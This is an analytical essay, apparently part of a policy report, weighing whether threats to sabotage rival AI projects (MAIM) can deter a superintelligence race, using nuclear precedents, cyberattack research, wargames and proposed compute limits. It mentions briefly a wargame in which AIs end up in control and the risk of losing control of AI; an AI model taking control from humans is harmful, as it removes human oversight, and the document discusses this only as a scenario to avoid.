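Something similar may hold for sabotage. A campaign that slows a project by a fraction *r* for *t* months delays it by *r* × *t* months. A year of the 25% slowdown that DeepCent suffers in *AI 2027* causes a three-month delay, the same as the single strike in the earlier example. At the later rate of 40%, the delay would be nearly five months.

A sabotage campaign is harder to carry out than a single strike because the victim learns from each attack, fixes the vulnerability and moves its work somewhere safer, so the attacker has to keep finding new ways in. Each attempt also risks exposure. If each covert attack has an independent 15% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one of ten is exposed is about 80%.

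David Abecassis of MIRI also has doubts about campaigns of sabotage. An attack on hardware would have to work on many kinds of machine owned by different organisations, which could notice it and switch off the power before it spread very far. Missiles and drones would also miss much of the equipment. Abecassis has not yet seen a tabletop exercise in which unrestricted spying, cyber warfare or even kinetic strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. The players' assumptions about recovery presumably also shaped the result.

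Iran attacked Amazon repeatedly, but outsiders can't easily tell how much damage the later strikes added. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes another attack around the beginning of April, a day after the Revolutionary Guards had threatened American technology companies. On 21 July, the Guards announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor the two governments confirmed this at the time, and BTW Media noted that Amazon's Bahrain region was already down and that the company's status page showed no new impact. The newsletter Shopifreaks, in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026), later cited Bloomberg's finding that satellite images showed damage at both sites, but not how severe it was.

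Bombing a data centre that is already out of service takes no more computing offline, but it may well lengthen the repair. Few companies would install billions of dollars' worth of new chips at a site that might be bombed again next month. The threat of another attack could therefore keep a data centre closed for longer than the physical damage would.

MAIM can work only if the leading state expects sabotage to set it back by about as long as its lead, or expects its rivals to be able to keep repeating the setback. Judging by what happened in Bahrain, physical attacks could plausibly delay a project that long if it is concentrated on a few sites. Covert and cyber sabotage are much more doubtful, since saved copies and continuing research may limit the loss from a dramatic failure to a few weeks. The evidence for long delays is therefore weakest for the milder methods, which Hendrycks prefers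 to kinetic strikes.

*AI 2027* assumes that only force would cause a long setback. What happened in the Gulf supports the part about force, but it isn't evidence about the effects of hacking. If AI gets good enough at hacking to keep a hardened project down for months, the Pentagon planners in the story would have an alternative to bombing, and MAIM's supporters would have the relatively mild threat they want. The attacks would still have to reach every project close enough to take the lead.

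## What past sabotage and simulated crises show

No state is known to have sabotaged a rival's bid for superintelligence. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, where the attacker also wanted to stop a rival from gaining a capability it might not be able to tolerate. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Stuxnet malware and the 2025 strikes on Iran all did serious physical damage, but experts still disagree about how long they delayed the programmes.

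### Osirak, 1981

France agreed in 1975 to supply Iraq with a research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic bomb. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Israeli agents filed a false patent to mislead Arab researchers, blew up reactor parts at a French factory in April 1979 and may have murdered three engineers. None of this stopped the project, and about two years after the factory explosion Israel moved from covert sabotage to bombing. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed the main reactor before it had ever run.

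Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay. They disagree mainly about what Iraq would have achieved with the reactor intact. Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, and they differ by a factor of eight. A very sophisticated bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build, needs about 5 kg of plutonium.

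| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, and thought 10 to 30 years most likely. All these figures assume that nobody would have noticed. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, while French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel. Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

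If Reiter is right, the raid couldn't have gained much time, because the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. The attacker also had the most alarming estimate. A state that fears a rival's AI project may well make the same mistake, without anyone like the French technicians to consult.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the 1981 raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but it also prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, so the programme may have begun before the raid. There is less doubt that the effort grew afterwards. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. A decade after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

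Defenders of the raid, such as the former US official Kenneth Pollack, reply that the delay was just long enough. Iraq had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War began, and sanctions and inspections after the war kept it from getting one. But the value of a delay depends on what happens during it, and Israel was lucky. The war happened because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have planned on in 1981.

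The UN Security Council condemned Israel's raid, but The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* concludes that Israel faced no serious consequences, since Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The United States or China would be less distracted if another state wrecked its leading AI project.

### Stuxnet and the 2021 explosion

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those installed.

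The journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some outside experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence did not show a setback to the programme as a whole, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing. Iran replaced the broken machines within months. The higher estimates therefore depend on assumptions about how fast Iran would have expanded without the sabotage, which is the same difficulty as with Osirak.

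Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on the websites of US banks and for wiping thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. These attacks may have been revenge, although Iran never said so. Stuxnet was successful sabotage by most standards, but Iran went on enriching uranium and then negotiated limits on its programme between 2013 and 2015.

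In 2013, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from the case that sophisticated cyber sabotage mostly adds to the power of states that are already strong, because it takes so much intelligence work and engineering. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because the state with the most reason to attack in an AI race is usually the one that is behind.

A later episode at Natanz is better evidence that sabotage can harden a target's resolve. In April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than it had ever gone, and its president presented this as the answer to the attack. Iran may also have wanted leverage in the ongoing talks to revive the nuclear deal, but the sabotage gave it a public reason to move closer to a weapon, the outcome the saboteur most wanted to prevent.

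### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June and hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program differed widely from the start. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in an early assessment that was leaked. The Pentagon said in early July that the delay was one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

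Some of these people may have been answering different questions. Getting a few centrifuges running is much easier than rebuilding the whole programme, just as an AI company could resume some training long before it replaced a bombed data centre. Iran also had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. After the strikes, inspectors couldn't confirm where it was. That stockpile is the closest thing in the nuclear cases to a file of model weights, because it is small, took years to produce and is easy to move.

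Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities throughout the fighting. Its response to the United States was much milder: it attacked an American base in Qatar with missiles after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country in early July. The attackers had set the programme back by an unknown amount and could now monitor less of it.

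While Israel was still bombing Iran, Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. No public evidence showed that Iran had built one by February 2026, when it was again at war with Israel and the United States. Eight months is too short to test the prediction, and Iran may have wanted a bomb more while being less able to make one. Any delay the 2025 strikes gained didn't bring a settlement, but the new war had other causes too, so it doesn't show that the strikes had failed.

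### Which programmes are easiest to stop

Braut-Hegghammer proposed a rough rule in a 2011 policy brief, International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state that has barely started a nuclear programme may give up after an attack, because rebuilding looks too expensive and foreign suppliers become reluctant. A state that has mastered the technology rebuilds faster, and many powerful people at home have an interest in continuing. An attack might even speed up its programme. States between these stages could respond in either way. Braut-Hegghammer presents this as a plausible hypothesis, which is fair, since the brief counts only three clear cases of targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure: a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Osirak, and an alleged Syrian reactor in 2007.

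A project on the verge of an intelligence recursion would be at the advanced end, with knowledge, money and many influential supporters. The brief also notes that attackers have targeted states suspected of developing an option to build nuclear weapons and left alone those on the threshold of having them. Under MAIM's main red line, states would do nearly the opposite, tolerating a rival's AI research until it came close to a recursion. The 2025 strikes on Iran weaken this pattern because Iran was very near the threshold, though it still had no bomb to retaliate with.

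None of the targets had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, before China had any, the United States considered attacking its nuclear programme and decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964. One recent attack did hit a nuclear power. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged a number of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in reply. But the two countries had already been at war for more than three years, and Russia kept most of its nuclear forces. We can mostly only guess how a nuclear power at peace would react to a missile strike on its most important AI project.

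The history is also a poor test of whether threats work, because people study the cases in which somebody attacked. At the United Nations in September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20%. For the next year Iran kept that stock below roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Iran may have had its own reasons, but this looks a good deal like successful deterrence. Unlike states racing to AGI, both sides also had the advantage of knowing how close Iran was to the line, because inspectors weighed the uranium and published the figure every three months.

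### Restraint after cyberattacks

In *AI 2027*, an American cyberattack comes shortly before a military stand-off around Taiwan. Research on how people respond to cyberattacks gives some reason to expect a calmer reaction.

In survey experiments published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they thought it was about as serious as the other attacks. Schneider had earlier reviewed war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found the players similarly cautious, so the effect isn't limited to surveys of the public.

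This suggests that *c* in the formula from the start, the chance that an attack leads to war, is smaller for hacking than for missiles that do the same harm. That favors the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder and supports Hendrycks's preference for cyberattacks over kinetic ones. A state that turns to missiles because hacking doesn't work loses this safeguard against war.

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that their nuclear command systems might be open to hacking, and others learned that they had a way into the enemy's. The greater danger came from the teams with a way in, which became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. A government with very capable AI hackers might become overconfident in the same way.

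There are several reasons to doubt that this restraint would survive a race to superintelligence. First, it seems to depend on what the attack does. In survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel, Ryan Shandler and colleagues found much stronger support for military retaliation when a cyberattack had killed people. A spoiled training run kills nobody, but it also differs from the ordinary damage that most respondents had in mind, since they were not told that their country might be at a rival's mercy within a year.

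Victims may also have shown restraint because the attacks did them little harm. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected, chiefly because expert hackers are scarce. AI agents could relieve that shortage. Because the record of restraint comes from a period of weak attacks, it may not predict how states would respond to stronger ones.

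*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that the change will be fast and that whoever is first will stay ahead. MAIM depends on leaders holding nearly the same beliefs, because a government that doesn't hold them has no reason to threaten sabotage. The people who showed restraint in the surveys were probably thinking about something much less important.

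Past attacks that did not lead to war are also limited evidence that future ones would be safe. Suppose states had carried out 100 serious cyberattacks on each other (an invented number) and none had led to war. The true risk could still be as high as 3% per attack, because at that rate 100 attacks would all pass without war about one time in twenty. Over a campaign of 20 attacks, a 3% risk each time adds up to a 46% chance of war. The real risk is probably much lower, but showing that a campaign is safe takes far stronger evidence than showing that a single attack is.

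### Intelligence Rising

Games about AI at least put players in the right situation. The fullest published account, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totaling nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

The usual teams are the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. A turn represents two years. Each team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. It can also keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

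In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching AGI. In a typical example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its project or steal the results. Some attacks were physical, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They think the runner-up feels justified in attacking because nothing guarantees its independence once the leader deploys its system.

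So the players often did what Hendrycks and colleagues expect of a state about to lose. The games gave less support to their conclusion that the leader will therefore hold back. Some companies and governments expected attacks, but they pooled their cyber defences and carried on. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

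In the simulations, fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, the players lost researchers and safety work, and the survivors had a strong reason to rush their systems into use. The usual calculations of how much time sabotage gains leave out this pressure to rush. Sabotage may delay superintelligence and still leave less time for caution if everyone hurries afterwards.

Players thought that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force, which fits the surveys. Yet a build-up of cyber power tended to be more destabilising than a build-up of troops and weapons. The facilitators suggest this is because teams could acquire cyber power in secret, whereas everybody could see a military build-up. MAIM relies heavily on cyber capabilities, so people may forgive a particular attack but be frightened by not knowing what else is coming.

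The games' facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires states to promise to respect each other's independence. But only a few games produced a deal to slow down or develop the technology together, and when they did, usually at least one team with a large research programme broke it.

Taiwan came up often. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against the island mainly because of computing power, and Chinese forces seized its chip factories. The seizures set American companies back considerably and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. Cutting off chips slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and left the teams more hostile and less trusting. In one typical example, China blocks Taiwan's chip exports, American research slows and the United States responds, but the escalation stays contained.

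### How much the players' choices can tell us

These findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the paper. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games and had shared their experiences with each other. Nobody counted the attacks, so "quite a few" could mean eight games or twenty. The facilitator decides how badly a blockade hurts research, so the finding that disruption slows AI but doesn't stop it partly reflects what the facilitators already believed.

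The players were not representative of any government. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry a great deal about AI risk. Of the games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. This means that mostly Europeans and Americans, playing Chinese roles, decided whether China would attack an American project, which is the choice that matters most for MAIM. The facilitators admit that players were less comfortable in these roles.

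A player who orders a strike on the last turn of a game also doesn't have to govern the country afterwards, so we would expect more attacks near the end than in reality. Players don't feel the fear or fatigue of a real crisis either, and it is hard to say whether that makes them more or less likely to attack.

The exercises David Abecassis of MIRI has seen had much the same result. Both sides sabotaged each other, which slowed progress but stopped neither. The agreement between exercises is mildly reassuring, but the people who run them tend to know each other's work and presumably make similar assumptions about how quickly a project recovers from sabotage.

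In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's computing capacity, a kind of strike that never happens in *AI 2027*. The exercise began about nine months before superintelligence, and the organisers gave China a capable leadership that regarded both uncontrolled AI and American dominance as unacceptable. China tried to arrange a pause but failed. It had little to offer an American government that was ahead and not very worried, and even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to take its side. AI development continued despite the strike, and the AIs ended up in control.

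By destroying so many chips, the strikes made each month of Taiwan's production larger relative to the remaining stock, a side effect that the MAIM literature seldom mentions. If the world has two years' worth of chips installed, a month's output adds about 4%. If missiles destroy three-quarters of the stock, it adds about 17%. A campaign against data centres could therefore move the conflict to the chip factories, and so to Taiwan, even if neither side wanted that.

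In a similar exercise, the American president was the one who feared AI and wanted a pause. The players agreed on one, and humans stayed in control. Two games can't establish much, but the contrast suggests that the leading state's desire to stop may matter more than its rival's ability to hurt it.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, including the one about rogue agents in which players wanted different policies depending on who was to blame. Some of its participants are closer to real decisions than the typical player of Intelligence Rising. In May 2026, RAND and the Californian retreat centre Sunnylands (2026) held a gathering for senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI companies, which included a "cyber surprise" exercise. But RAND uses these games mainly to prepare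 people for a crisis, which a game can do well without predicting what anyone will do. Girven, writing about the series, likewise describes preparedness as a discipline to practise in advance.

Two Moonshots is the RAND exercise most directly relevant to sabotage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Players advising the US president learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants the government's help.

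The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and their responses then depended largely on what they thought AGI would be worth. Those who believed the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it quickly enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but reduce stability between the two countries. This fits the RAND study's finding about preventive attack, and the players differed even though they were looking at the same intelligence reports. Players who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

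## Whether vulnerability or resilience makes states safer

MAIM's supporters and several researchers at RAND give governments opposite advice about how to build data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack, so that no state can bid for dominance from a site its rivals can't reach. The RAND researchers want governments to spread projects out, back them up and harden them, so that nobody gains much by attacking. Governments can't put this decision off for long, because a site's location and construction are hard to change later.

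### What the superpowers left exposed in 1972

Barnett and Scher draw a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement not to put projects out of reach of sabotage. They suggest studying a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and ask what a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

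The 1972 treaty did, however, originally let each side defend its capital and one field of missile silos, and the United States chose to defend silos in North Dakota. Both sides could still hide missiles on submarines. The superpowers left their cities mostly exposed but took great care to protect the weapons they would need to retaliate.

This is why Mazarr says MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence. In the Cold War, weapons that could survive an attack made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM's threat is credible only if a first strike would work. He concedes that both sides explored first-strike weapons, but he thinks their senior leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

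The 1972 treaty is a good precedent for leaving data centres exposed if they are like cities, valuable things that a rival can hold hostage. It is a poor one if they are like missiles, part of what a country would fight with, because Cold War planners spent decades trying to avoid leaving missiles exposed. At present data centres are probably closer to cities, since a country that lost them would still have its missiles. But the more a country relies on AI for hacking and military planning, the more of its ability to hit back it would lose along with its data centres. In a crisis, its leaders might want to use that AI before they lost it. So exposure could be tolerable early in the race and dangerous near the end, when MAIM is supposed to matter most.

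MAIM's supporters could answer that a superintelligence project is more like the missile shield, because it could cancel a rival's deterrent. But the superpowers gave up most of their shields by signing a treaty they could verify by satellite, and neither enforced it by threatening to bomb the other's construction sites. The treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller nuclear states.

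### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI development into "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". These correspond roughly to denial, punishment and positive incentives.

Protection includes air and cyber defences, concealment and decoys, tougher buildings and software, and spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. It doesn't depend on a rival believing anyone's promises. But a government has to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can choose targets the government left unprotected. Preemption means destroying a rival's means of attack before it can use them. If the United States or China tried this against the other, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

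Punishment may cost less, but it deters a rival only if the rival believes the threat. Putting valuable sites near civilians can make the threat more believable, because an attack on those sites looks more likely to escalate. MAIM's supporters instead recommend building data centres far from cities, because they want sabotage to stay limited. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, but that might also make it easier for a leader to order.

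Reassurance makes leaving the rival alone look better than attacking it. Mueller cites Japan as a warning, because its leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 when they saw their situation as desperate. He suggests that American and Chinese companies could exchange technology or develop AI together, and that the US could be more open about its intentions. He expects these offers to work best if the benefits continue only while both sides behave well.

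Mueller also lists leaving one's own AI infrastructure open to attack as a form of reassurance, citing Hendrycks and colleagues. A country is less frightening if its rivals know they could punish it later. But the rivals have to believe that the punishment would be severe enough to restrain it. Losing a few data centres would hurt a country far less than being hit by a few nuclear warheads, and Mueller suspects that nuclear weapons may be a special case because so few of them can do so much damage.

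A country can combine parts of all three approaches, but as Mueller points out, it can't maximise both protection and vulnerability. A country following the RAND plans of 2026 would choose protection.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to the whole period before AGI. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects whichever state reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would not derail its progress, and to develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that rivals might suddenly field.

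Under their plan, the United States would try to avoid disaster whatever course the race took, and to keep as many options open as possible. They say explicitly that the plan is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

In the model of states A and B, resilience lowers *s*, the chance that a strike stops the project. Countering a rival's new weapons lowers *L*, what a state loses if its rival gets there first. If the United States did both, it would have less reason to attack China, because it would lose less by coming second. China's attacks would be less likely to work, but China would fear an American superintelligence as much as before unless it adopted a similar plan of its own.

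### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr also tries to address that fear. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with a formal pledge by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress, which Washington could make official doctrine. The two countries would also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would restrain its use of new AI capabilities so that others did not expect it to subjugate them.

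The strategy's next element is intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, and on early signs that someone is misusing AI or losing control of it. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence on rival armed forces. The element after that is enough investment in AI and its use to avoid falling decisively behind.

The last element, resilience, is the main one. For AI projects, it means hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating them. For society, it means much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, practice running essential services when some systems are down, and work on keeping AI under control.

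Mazarr stresses resilience because he thinks a long series of separate emergencies is more likely than a single moment when a rival takes over. A terrorist might make a pathogen, or a model might do serious harm without anyone intending it. Destroying a Chinese data centre would do nothing about most of these emergencies, whereas good disaster planning helps regardless of who or what caused them.

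Resilient Equilibrium combines defense with the threat of retaliation. Mazarr wants countries to have many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The pledge rules out striking first at an AI project but still lets countries threaten to strike back.

The pledge looks like the weakest part. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and American officials have often doubted it. A promise not to sabotage AI would be even harder to verify, since a covert attack can pass for an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt in AI development unless they could detect and stop cheating, and the same doubt applies to a voluntary promise not to interfere. Mazarr himself regards the pledge only as a base for further measures. The pledge would also be awkward if American intelligence learned that a Chinese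 project was about to lose control of its AI, because the United States would have promised not to interfere.

Root finds that the option of a preemptive strike makes the race less stable, which gives some support to Mazarr's emphasis on resilience. Rivals have less to gain from attacking a project that can survive the attack, whereas a promise would still leave them the option to strike.

### A bunker seen from the other side

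Hendrycks and Khoja accept some kinds of protection but want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A state planning a bid for dominance would want the same bunkers and air defences as one that only feared attack, so a rival that saw them would not know why they were built.

Mueller replies, in effect, that protection is fairly harmless, because most measures that protect an AI industry add little to a country's offensive power and many kinds of resilience threaten nobody. But missile defences also added little offensive power, and the superpowers limited them because they take away the other side's ability to retaliate. Protecting a data centre is similarly provocative if a rival is counting on being able to destroy it. A state that has adopted MAIM will therefore find a rival's protected data centres much more alarming than a state that never planned to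 attack would.

Spare transformers and backup copies of hospital records would be easier to accept than moving frontier training into a mountain, because they look like ordinary good management. Governments could perhaps agree to allow backups for the services people rely on and forbid bunkers for training. Even this agreement would weaken MAIM a little. In the model's first case, A holds back partly because a strike does other damage, *K*, worth 20. If backups cut *K* to less than about 11, A races.

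Hardening also takes time, and a rival that expects a project to become too well protected to attack has a reason to strike before then. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of stopping a project now and will have a 20% chance once the protection is finished. With the model's other numbers, an attacker with a 20% chance of being caught would strike now if it thought the project was at least 24% likely to become a bid for dominance. With a 90% chance of being caught, it would need to be about 71% sure. Once the protection was finished, it wouldn't strike in either case, even if it were certain. The most dangerous period would therefore be while the protection was being built. Quick, inconspicuous measures such as moving copies and improving cybersecurity shorten that period, while large construction projects lengthen it.

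Mueller wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, which would have left the United States some years to build its protection. If forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, the country could reach the most tense part of the race with that protection half built.

Mueller warns that the companies that own the data centres will probably resist measures that make them less efficient unless someone convinces them of the need, and the government has only limited influence over them. The more a country thinks it would gain by reaching AGI first, the less it will want to slow down to protect itself.

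Resilience also does little to restrain the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers: a rival could overtake a country, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. It calls any analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete". Mazarr includes alignment in his resilience programme, but he also wants the United States to keep up. If China follows the same advice, both countries will be well protected but still hurrying to avoid falling behind.

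### Living with exposed data centres

Data centres that are vulnerable to sabotage are vulnerable in every crisis, including one unrelated to superintelligence. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Neither would need to see a red line crossed first. These targets will become more tempting as AI becomes more important, and under MAIM states would already be prepared to attack them.

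Those preparations are themselves dangerous. If each country's hackers are already inside the other's networks, and neither country knows how much access the other has, both may enter a confrontation expecting to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this as one way AI could lead to a war that neither side would have chosen if it had known more.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that heavily protecting projects would be worse than leaving them vulnerable. Rivals could neither see the projects nor stop them, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. This is a good reply to a plan that relies only on physical protection. It is weaker against Mazarr's plan, which includes openness and assurances, though that plan raises the question of how a country can hide and disperse its projects while convincing a rival that it has nothing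 to hide.

Governments may find it hard to keep projects exposed even if they want to. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large, has much spare capacity and belongs mostly to several private companies, so making all of it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult physically and politically. A president would have to tell those companies to leave themselves open to Chinese attack.

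Exposure may also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many places will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. Barnett and Scher suggest that saboteurs may eventually run out of methods. To keep a regime that relied on mutual vulnerability, states that distrusted each other would then have to agree to maintain it actively, as they would a treaty.

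### Moving the line to chips

MIRI proposes drawing the red line at chips and concentrations of compute. The dispute over protecting AI projects would then matter less, because states would no longer have to rely on attacking a project that was already close to superintelligence.

David Abecassis's critique for MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. Nobody should be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must appear able and willing to carry it out. The threatened cost must outweigh the gain, and the threatened state must respond to costs and benefits. A limit on chips meets the first three conditions better than a limit on recursion does. It may also make it easier for the threatened cost to outweigh the gain, because a state years from superintelligence risks less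 by giving way than one weeks from it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe what such a limit could involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit would have ruled out training DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times as much computation. People could go on using existing models.

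To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors physical access to data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take roughly two to four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, depending on the numerical precision used. A secret project would need many times more chips, which inspectors and spies could detect.

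Scher and colleagues do not think a limit on compute is enough. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the limit would match one that takes a hundred times as much compute today. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. They think this monitoring would be very intrusive but possible, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research.

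Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo some of AI's benefits, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, companies and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. They argue that resilience would not be enough because some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better tools for a while.

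Under the agreement, members could still sabotage a project that broke the rules if diplomacy and sanctions failed. But the threat of sabotage would enforce a rule that inspectors could check, and a violation would leave more time for milder measures.

Timing is the most serious practical problem. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but saw no political will to do so. They stressed the need to stop before anyone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. A year later, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, if METR's estimate is right, and a new agreement would probably need some of those more invasive controls from the start.

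### Exposure, protection and early limits compared

The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that governments actually carry out each plan.

| | Exposed projects (MAIM) | Protected projects (RAND) | Early limit on compute (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis stability | Poor | Poor during construction, good afterwards | Good while inspectors have access |
| Arms-race stability | Fair, if leaders believe the threat | Poor | Good, if the limit keeps up with better algorithms |
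| Protection against losing control of AI | Some | Little | Most, if it starts early enough |

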